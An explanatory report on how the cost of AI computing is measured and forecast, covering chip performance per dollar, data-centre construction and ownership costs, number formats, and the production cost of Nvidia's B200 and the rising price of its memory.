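# Forecasting the Falling Cost of AI Chips and Data Centres, and What Hardware Breakthroughs Could Change

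## What the cost of AI computing consists of

The cost of AI computing is the money that companies spend on the chips, buildings and electricity used to train AI models and run them for users. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts worldwide spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. How much computing such sums will buy in five years depends on how fast the cost falls. Forecasting that is difficult because people use "cost" for several quantities, which have different units and have recently moved at different speeds and even in different directions.

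### Chips, racks and data centres

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, which receives most of the world's spending on these chips, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), after their original use. Google designs its own, the TPU. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, and often count them in "H100-equivalents".

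Accelerators work in large groups. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators, and a server rack is a cabinet of servers, a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and its processors use over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. A data centre is a group of buildings full of racks, plus the cooling machinery, substations and backup generators they need.

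A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers it can do in a second. This figure depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the same chip do more operations, and halving the bits generally doubles the speed. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figure but that most AI work does not use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database therefore halves the H100's advertised 3.958 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second to 1.979 quadrillion. To compare chips that use different formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits gets the same score in both formats.

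Data centre capacity is measured in megawatts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that all the computers can draw at their peak. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies GPU power by 1.53 to get server power, by a further 1.14 to include the rest of the IT equipment, and by 1.4 to cover the whole facility. Peak facility power is therefore 2.44 times GPU power, and the GPUs account for about 41% of the site's peak draw.

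The cost per gigawatt therefore depends on which power is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a typical site with its computers at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. All three figures divide nearly the same cost by different measures of power, so the lower current figures don't show a collapse in price. Dividing the 2025 figure by 1.14 to convert it to IT power gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the current $38 billion.

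### Four meanings of cost

| Quantity | Usual unit | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price per unit of speed | FLOP/s per dollar, or its inverse | The chip, paid for once |
| Construction cost | Dollars per megawatt | Land, building, power and cooling equipment, without the computers |
| Yearly cost of ownership | Dollars per year, for a chip or a megawatt | One year's share of the purchase costs, plus electricity, upkeep, staff and taxes |
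| Rental price | Dollars per chip per hour | Whatever a customer pays for the use of a chip |

Most charts of long-term progress show a chip's speed relative to its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, plots FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. An H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so at the $26,000 price that Epoch AI uses for 2025, it provides about 76 billion operations per second for each dollar.

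That price covers only the chip's module, and outsiders know even this only roughly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the price of an H100 server at around $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items. A server normally holds eight chips, so the $190,000 estimate comes to under $24,000 per chip, less than Epoch AI's figure for the chip alone. Two careful estimates can easily differ by that much because large buyers negotiate in private.

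The rental price follows demand, whereas the other entries in the table are costs of production. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall because buyers could now get better chips for their money. Nvidia's newer GB300, which accounted for more than half of the spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, gave about 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 at that year's prices, by Epoch AI's figures. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices sharply as memory became more expensive, and some operators delayed or cancelled their purchases, which tightened the rental market further.

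### Spreading a purchase price over the years

To add a chip bought once to an electricity bill that comes every month, a forecaster has to turn the purchase price into a yearly charge. Dividing by the years of use is not enough, because the money tied up in the chip could have earned a return elsewhere. The standard tool is the capital recovery factor:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital (the blend of interest and shareholders' returns that the owner must pay) and n is the number of years of use. The formula converts the purchase price into n equal year-end payments that are together worth that price today. A payment A due in year t is worth A / (1 + r)^t now, so the n payments are worth A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. Setting this equal to the price and solving for A gives the price multiplied by the factor.

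If the cost of capital is 10%, a $26,000 chip used for five years costs its owner 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^−5), or 26.4%, of its price each year. That is about $6,860 a year, or 78 cents for every hour of the year, whether the chip is busy or idle. This is less than half of the lowest market rent of $1.70 an hour, and the difference has to cover the rest of the server, the building, the electricity and any profit.

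Epoch AI currently puts the cost of the building at $12 million per megawatt of IT power. Over twenty years at the same 10%, the factor is 0.1 / (1 − 0.149), or 0.117, which gives a yearly charge of about $1.4 million per megawatt.

The building's yearly charge is sensitive mainly to the cost of capital, and the chip's mainly to its lifetime. The cost of capital makes up more than half of the building's charge, since the building's factor would be only 0.05 without it. Raising r from 10% to 12% adds 14% to the charge for the building but only 5% to the charge for the chip. Shortening the chip's life from five years to three raises its factor by about half, to 0.40. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, which uses factors of 0.24 for computers and 0.13 for buildings, the yearly cost of ownership is about $8.5 billion, but it would be $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted three years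 and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Nobody knows that lifetime in advance, because an owner retires a chip when its earnings no longer cover its electricity and its place in the building. Choosing n in the formula therefore requires a forecast of future rents.

The factor also depends on whether the rate includes inflation. NLR's *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, a reference page from a US national energy laboratory, gives the same formula, with real and nominal versions of the factor. With the laboratory's assumed inflation of 2.5%, a nominal rate of 10% is a real rate of 7.3%, and the five-year factor drops from 0.264 to 0.246. Either version works as long as the other costs in the sum are in the same kind of dollars, real or nominal.

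### When one part becomes cheaper

News of a hardware breakthrough often concerns one component. Suppose that the component makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper. The rest of the cost, 1 − s, stays as it was, and the component now costs s/k. The total falls to

1 − s + s/k

of its old level. However large k grows, the total never drops below 1 − s. (Computer engineers know the same algebra as Amdahl's law, where it limits the gain from speeding up one part of a program.)

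Cooling accounts for about 4% of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to estimates from the brokerage Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, so even free cooling would save only 4%. All mechanical and electrical equipment together accounts for nearly a third, so halving its price would cut the total by about 17%. Servers and networks make up $26 billion of Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, or 68%, so halving their price would cut the total by 34%.

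A component's share of the cost should be calculated from the total that the question is about. Construction is 32% of what the owner of that gigawatt pays up front but, using the two factors worked out above, only 17% of the yearly capital charge, because the building lasts four times as long as the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and similarly found that IT equipment dominates the capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. Even doubling electricity prices in their model reduced the American site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by only $441 million.

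This limit does not apply to an invention that raises the output of the whole machine. If a site does m times as much work for the same money, the cost of each operation falls to 1/m, because the building, cables and staff become more productive along with the chip. Such an invention can save money even if it makes the chip more expensive. If a chip costs twice as much but runs four times as fast, and servers and networks double in price with it, the site costs 1.68 times as much, but each operation costs 1.68 / 4, or 42% of what it did. This assumes that the new chip draws no more power than the old one. If it draws twice as much, each chip also needs twice the building, and the figure rises to 50%.

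Nvidia's chips have become more expensive, but their speed has risen much faster than their price. Epoch AI calculates that, in constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it is roughly 200 times as fast.

### The price of a given ability

AI users pay for answers, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, measured this decline on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens, or word fragments, it read and wrote by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how fast this price fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score.

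The headline estimate is that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimated factor is 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in price at all. These estimates exclude every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Including all models lowers the GPQA-Diamond estimate to a factor of 3.8 a year.

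Only a small part of this comes from hardware. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone may download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices near cost. Those prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

The factor of 1.43 corresponds to costs falling by 30% a year, but the title of the cited Epoch AI estimate refers to performance per dollar improving by around 30%. That would be a factor of 1.3, or a 23% fall in cost. The difference hardly matters here, because dividing 4.6 by 1.3 instead of 1.43 gives about 3.5 instead of 3.2. Over a ten-year hardware forecast, however, the same confusion would turn a 14-fold gain into a 35-fold one.

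Although a fixed level of ability became cheaper, running the best model available cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length before answering. Chip prices alone would not have been enough to predict either trend.

### What a forecast has to state

The forecast "AI chips will be twice as cheap by 2028" can be checked only if it specifies the quantity being measured and the number format. Forecasts of rents must also specify the kind of price. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The number format matters because adding a faster 4-bit mode to a chip does not make it faster at 8 bits.

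The buyer matters because Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs, while most other companies pay Nvidia's price, which includes Nvidia's profit. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much speed per dollar as an H100, but an outside customer could not have bought it at Google's price. The date matters because gains come in jumps, when a new generation of chips takes over the market. The choice between nominal and real dollars also matters, even over a few years. According to Epoch AI, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which is 15% more speed per nominal dollar. In real dollars, the gain from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 was 25%.

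A checkable forecast would be that accelerators sold worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2028 will deliver at least 2.8 trillion bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by bits) per dollar of purchase price, in constant 2025 dollars. The calculation would value Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 1.4 trillion.

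## Measuring how fast AI chips have become better value

In that example forecast, speed per dollar doubles between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, which would be slow by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave that rate in November 2026. Other estimates range from 15% to almost 70% a year, mostly because they count different chips, prices and number formats.

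### From a list of prices to a growth rate

An estimate starts with a list of chips, each with a speed, a price and a date. Speeds come from manufacturers' data sheets, but prices are harder to find. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs but had to drop about a third of them from the price analysis.

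The next step is to remove inflation by dividing each price by a price index for its date. No index tracks the price of AI equipment as a whole, so Our World in Data uses the US consumer price index, which at least shows what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses the same index, while Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices in nominal dollars. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's estimate falls from 49% a year to 45%.

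The researcher then fits a curve. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year follows

Y = α × e^(βt)

where Y is performance per dollar, t is time in years, and α and β are constants. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln Y = ln α + βt

Ordinary least squares finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the data points. Working with logarithms also keeps the newest chips from dominating the fit, since a point 10% above the line counts the same in 2007 as in 2025. The slope β then gives both of the usual headline numbers:

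yearly growth = e^β − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / β

A slope of 0.399 gives growth of 49% a year and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.74 years.

Some researchers fit dollars per unit of speed instead of performance per dollar, so their trend line slopes downwards and their percentages are smaller for the same improvement. If the price of a unit of speed falls by a fraction f each year, performance per dollar grows by 1 / (1 − f) − 1 each year.

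### Weighting chips by what buyers spend

A plain list gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same influence as one that filled whole data centres. Epoch AI avoids this by combining prices and specifications for 24 chips with estimates of how many of each were sold. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

TPP, or total processing performance, is the product of speed and bits described earlier, and i runs over the chips. The top of the fraction is all the computing power sold in the quarter and the bottom is all the money spent on it. The result is the same as averaging each chip's performance per dollar in proportion to its share of spending, so anyone can check a quarter by hand. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025:

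| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32, so the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. An H100 provides about 609 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, and 2.32 times that is the 1.4 trillion quoted earlier. A plain average of the six rows would be higher, at 2.96, because it would give the TPU v6e and the GB300 equal weight, although buyers spent twenty times as much on the GB300.

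Repeating the sum for all twelve quarters and fitting a line to the logarithms reproduces the 49%. But the quarterly figures don't follow that line closely. The average was 0.92 at the start of 2023 and 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024. It reached 2.27 in the third quarter of 2025, then rose by 2.5% in the fourth. Epoch AI estimates growth at 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that.

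Buyers caused this pattern by switching chips at nearly the same time. Through 2023 and much of 2024, they mostly bought H100s, in growing numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, then rose from zero to 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Once most buyers had switched, the average could rise little further until the next generation.

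Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. The interval comes from bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data, allowing repeats, refits the line each time, and measures the spread of the slopes. It probably understates the uncertainty about the underlying pace, because the data include only one large change of chip generation. A series that stopped in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress, and resampling it could not have revealed the jump that followed.

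Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at close to cost, which overstates their value for money relative to Nvidia's. So far, this has raised the average but barely affected the trend. With only the Nvidia lines that Epoch AI lists separately (the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300), the average for the last quarter of 2025 drops from 2.32 to 2.13, and the fitted growth rate drops from 49% to 48%.

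That may change as Google's chips take a larger share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, one of Google's manufacturing partners, at about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's. If a tenth of all spending in late 2025 had moved from GB300s to TPU v6e chips, the average would have risen by 15% even with no chip's price falling. Google would have got more computing for its money, but a company that has to pay Nvidia's prices would have gained nothing.

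### What shorter number formats add

Much of the improvement in AI chips has come from doing less precise arithmetic. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, which compares the cost of storing AI-generated images with the cost of generating them again on demand. They fitted trends to data-centre GPUs and found that the price per unit of speed fell by about 30% a year at a fixed 16-bit precision, and by about 41% a year when they rated each chip at the lowest precision its matrix-multiplying circuits support.

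Those rates are equivalent to performance per dollar growing by 43% and 69% a year, or doubling every 1.9 and 1.3 years. A company whose models work well in the shortest number format available got the faster rate, while one that needed 16 bits throughout got the slower rate. Zheng and colleagues used the 30% decline in their projections because it was more conservative.

Even the 16-bit trend includes a gain that chip designers can't repeat. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one go. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that these, together with the direct support for 16-bit arithmetic that Nvidia had added a year earlier, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Zheng and colleagues give a price of $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100 and $16 for the B200 of 2024, a fall of only about 22% a year. Their set of chips also includes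 the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores, and this probably explains much of the steeper fitted decline.

The largest claims about chip progress combine several kinds of gain. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI computing performance rose a thousandfold in eight years. It compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Skipping zeros (sparsity) doubles the B200's figure, and the shorter number format quadruples it. Without these two effects the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%. Both rates also leave out price, and the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 14.8% a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

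Epoch AI's TPP measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format used, which is meant to cancel out the effect of the format. This works if halving the bits doubles the speed, but on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips it more than doubles it. One of them, the B300, does 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and about 3.1 times as many, 14,000 trillion, at 4 bits. Its score is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

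Epoch AI's figure for the closely related GB300 appears to be based on its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100, which scores 19 × 16, or 304. That implies a score of about 61,000 for the GB300, and only the 4-bit score is close to that.

This matters because the GB300 accounts for a large share of spending. Scaling down its performance per dollar by the B300's ratio of 8-bit to 4-bit scores lowers it from 2.33 to about 1.50 times that of an H100, below the older GB200's. Refitting the twelve quarters with that correction gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling time of 2.1 years. Nearly a fifth of the headline rate depends on buyers being able to use 4-bit arithmetic.

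### Why earlier estimates were slower

Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) tracked 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs on Amazon, Newegg and eBay between 2011 and early 2020. Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period to exclude one-off bargains, then fitted a trend to the lowest remaining price per FLOPS.

How fast prices fell depended heavily on the type of arithmetic. The price of a unit of 32-bit speed fell by 13% a year, which means a tenfold fall takes about 17 years. The price fell by 21% a year for 16-bit speed and by 40% a year for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Bergal suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly catching up as designers gave it more of the chip, and that its faster fall in price didn't reflect a more fundamental advance.

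Shop prices also rose during shortages, as in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of cards. Launch prices don't reflect these swings or later discounts. In Bergal's data, they showed a faster 32-bit trend than shop prices did, with the price per unit of performance falling tenfold in about 12.5 years.

In 2022, Epoch AI examined 470 GPU models released by Nvidia, AMD and Intel between 2006 and 2021, counting each model once regardless of sales. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the cards with the best value each month.

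In 2022, Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time below two years was implausible. It attributed part of the faster machine-learning trend to laboratories choosing better cards, which it did not regard as progress in the hardware itself. Its current figure of 1.7 years is below that limit, but it is an average weighted by spending, which deliberately counts a shift towards better chips as a gain. The 2022 study measured the value of the chips on offer rather than the value buyers got for their money.

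Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) narrowed the sample to chips that developers used for AI. For the 33 with usable prices, 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Google only rented out its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from the rent, assuming a 40% profit margin.

By then, 32-bit speed had become a poor guide to a chip's value for AI, because it doesn't count the extra speed chips gain at lower precision. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. On average, chips ran about eight times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 ran about fifteen times as fast.

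Gundlach and colleagues took their 30% figure for cheaper hardware from another Epoch AI estimate, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). Epoch AI priced a leading GPU by dividing the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price includes a share of the rest of the server. It adjusted this price with a producer price index for the data industry.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that value for money improved by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits, using only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They give two reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's older work. Epoch AI's sample included many devices that few AI companies use, and it fitted separate trends for tensor cores and ordinary cores, so neither trend included the gain from switching to tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two because both take up the same limited space on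 a chip. Their 41% is closer to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate than it looks, since that estimate is 45% in nominal dollars.

Converted to the same units, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Chips and period | Number format | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | Best value in online shops, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 15% | 5 years |
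| AI Impacts | Best value in online shops, 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-add | 67% | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% (nominal) | 2.0 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, 2016–2024 | 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years |
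| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, 2016–2024 | Lowest available | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Estimates for data-centre chips at a fixed 16-bit precision agree fairly well that value has improved by a little over 40% a year. Correcting for the GB300 brings Epoch AI's recent figure close to that rate, so the evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 is weaker than a comparison of 30% with 49% suggests.

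### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these trends use peak speeds from data sheets, which chips rarely reach in practice. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's figures are based on a "boost" clock rate that a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Epoch AI estimated that AI training achieves between 20% and 70% of peak speed, depending on the model and how developers divide the work among chips. Zheng and colleagues assume 40%.

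If every chip reached the same share of its peak performance, say 40%, every point on the logarithmic chart would move down by the same distance and the slope would not change. But if that share fell from 40% to 30% over three years, growth of 49% a year based on peak performance would be only 35% a year based on achieved performance.

Memory is the main reason to expect such a slip. A processor can calculate only with data that has arrived from memory, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives, has grown slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar rose by at most 7.8% a year, against 41% for 16-bit speed. At 7.8% a year, the amount of work a dollar buys doubles only about every nine years for jobs limited entirely by memory bandwidth. Jobs that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data are much less affected. Shorter formats help with memory too, since a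 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space and transfer time of a 16-bit one.

In tests on real workloads, SemiAnalysis found in August 2026 that long conversations with AI agents strain the capacity of a chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory mounted beside the processor. The system then has to move data out to slower memory and back, so its speed depends partly on how well the software manages this. With short, single requests of fixed length, the results depend mostly on the speed of the chip and its basic software.

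Yet in the latest figures, achieved performance has grown faster than peak performance. According to Epoch AI in November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore did almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Better software probably explains part of this gain, and it can speed up old chips as well as new ones. For agents, at least, a forecast based on peak speed per dollar would have been too pessimistic that year, even though the slow growth of memory bandwidth suggested it would be too optimistic.

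## What makes up a chip's price and how far each part can fall

How long the trend can last depends on where the gains come from, because some sources have more room for improvement than others. An AI chip's price is its manufacturing cost plus the seller's markup. For Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, the markup is roughly four to five times the manufacturing cost.

### The cost of making a B200

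Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the production cost as follows, with the last row being what remains of the total:

| Part | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

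The logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and packaging joins them to the memory. Epoch AI's inputs are enough to check most of the table. Memory at $15 per gigabyte comes to $2,880. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, charges about $17,000 for a wafer, the 30-centimetre disc of silicon that the dies are cut from. About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $436, and two cost about $870.

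When a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost. The loss for each good chip is

(die cost + memory cost) × (1/y − 1)

where y is the share of packages that pass. Epoch AI assumes that y lies between 65% and 95%. At 80%, the loss is $3,800 × 0.25, or $950.

Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, which implies a gross margin of 79% to 84%. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, probably because it sells most of its chips inside servers and racks, whose other components have lower margins. Gross margin leaves out research and software costs, so it is not the same as profit.

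### How a saving reaches the buyer

If the B200 cost nothing to make and Nvidia still earned the same number of dollars on each one, the price would fall by only 16% to 21%. But a seller may instead aim for a fixed percentage margin m, in which case

price = production cost / (1 − m)

and at a margin of 80%, every dollar saved in the factory takes five dollars off the price.

Halving the cost of the logic dies would save $450 directly and about $110 in packaging losses, together 9% of the production cost. The price would fall by 9% if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, but by less than 2% if it kept the same margin in dollars. During a shortage, the price might not fall at all. Forecasting prices therefore requires forecasting margins as well as production costs.

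### Transistors, packages and specialised circuits

Each new manufacturing process fits more transistors on a wafer, but the wafer also costs more. The cost per transistor falls only if the number of working transistors on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's price. The cost per transistor has little effect on the price of an AI chip, because logic is a small part of the chip's cost. Doubling the wafer price to $34,000 would add about $1,100 to the cost of a B200, including the larger packaging losses, which is around 3% of what buyers pay.

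Extra transistors can be worth having even when each one costs as much as before, because they raise the output of the whole site. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the B200. Its 16-bit speed is 1.6 times that of the GB300, which has the same number of transistors as the B200. If a new process brings a 1.6-fold gain every two years, it contributes growth of about 26% a year.

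Chipmakers can make packages larger, but they have little room to enlarge the dies, because the machines that print circuits onto wafers expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time. The B200's dies are already close to that limit, which is why Nvidia joined two of them. A second die doubles the speed but also roughly doubles the cost of silicon and memory, so any gain in speed per dollar has to come from sharing other parts and shortening the connections. Better yields could still lower the cost. If every B200 package passed its test, the chip would cost about 15% less to make.

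Packaging also shows how quickly a shortage can ease. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging used in most AI chips grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. Packaging's share of the cost of AI chip components fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025.

Tensor cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, a gain that came only once, but designers can still give one kind of arithmetic more of the chip at the expense of another. Between the GB300 and Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold while 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold. More than half of the 8-bit gain therefore came from design changes that did little for 16-bit work.

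### What is left below 4 bits

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number can take 16, and a 2-bit number can take only four. Nvidia's chips went from 16-bit numbers in 2016 to 4-bit numbers in 2024. If each of those two halvings doubled the speed, together they made the chips about 19% faster each year. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, so if each also doubled the speed, shorter numbers could make chips at most another four times faster.

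The saving in memory would be a little smaller. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. This makes up for the coarse steps between values but adds half a bit per number. A 2-bit format with the same scaling would reduce storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, a factor of 1.8.

Some models can work with very short numbers. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained language models whose weights, the numbers a model learns, were all −1, 0 or 1. At 3 billion weights, these models matched 16-bit models of the same size. But the values passing through them still had 8 bits, and a chip needs special circuits to gain much speed from combining such short weights with 8-bit values. Nvidia's published specifications for Rubin list no format shorter than 4 bits, and 6-bit arithmetic runs no faster on it than 8-bit. Any further gain in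 speed from shorter numbers will require later chips.

### A forecast of physical limits

In *Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when GPUs would stop improving. They related the speed of past GPUs to features such as transistor size and the number of processing cores, then projected those features forward, assuming that transistors can't shrink beyond roughly the size of a silicon atom. Their model predicted that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

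Rubin does 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so it passed the bottom of that range a year before the earliest predicted plateau. The top of the range is almost eight times as fast. The forecast could still prove right, but it has been of little use for predicting the cost of AI because it concerns ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, Rubin does 35,000 trillion operations per second. A limit on transistor size eventually restricts every format, but designers have still been able to use the same transistors for shorter numbers and put more dies in a package.

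### Memory

Unlike the other parts, memory has taken up a growing share of the component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that this share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Allowing for uncertainty about memory's own cost, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%. These would overlap only if every other cost were also wrong by as much as possible in the opposite direction, but errors of that kind would probably distort both estimates in the same way. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

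At first this was largely because chips carried more memory. The H100 has 80 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and Rubin has 288 GB. In 2026, the price per gigabyte became a problem too. In June 2026, Bernstein put Rubin's type of high-bandwidth memory at $16.60 per gigabyte and expected about $53 in 2027, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The memory on one Rubin chip would cost about $4,800 at the lower price and $15,300 at the higher one, which is more than twice the cost of making an entire B200.

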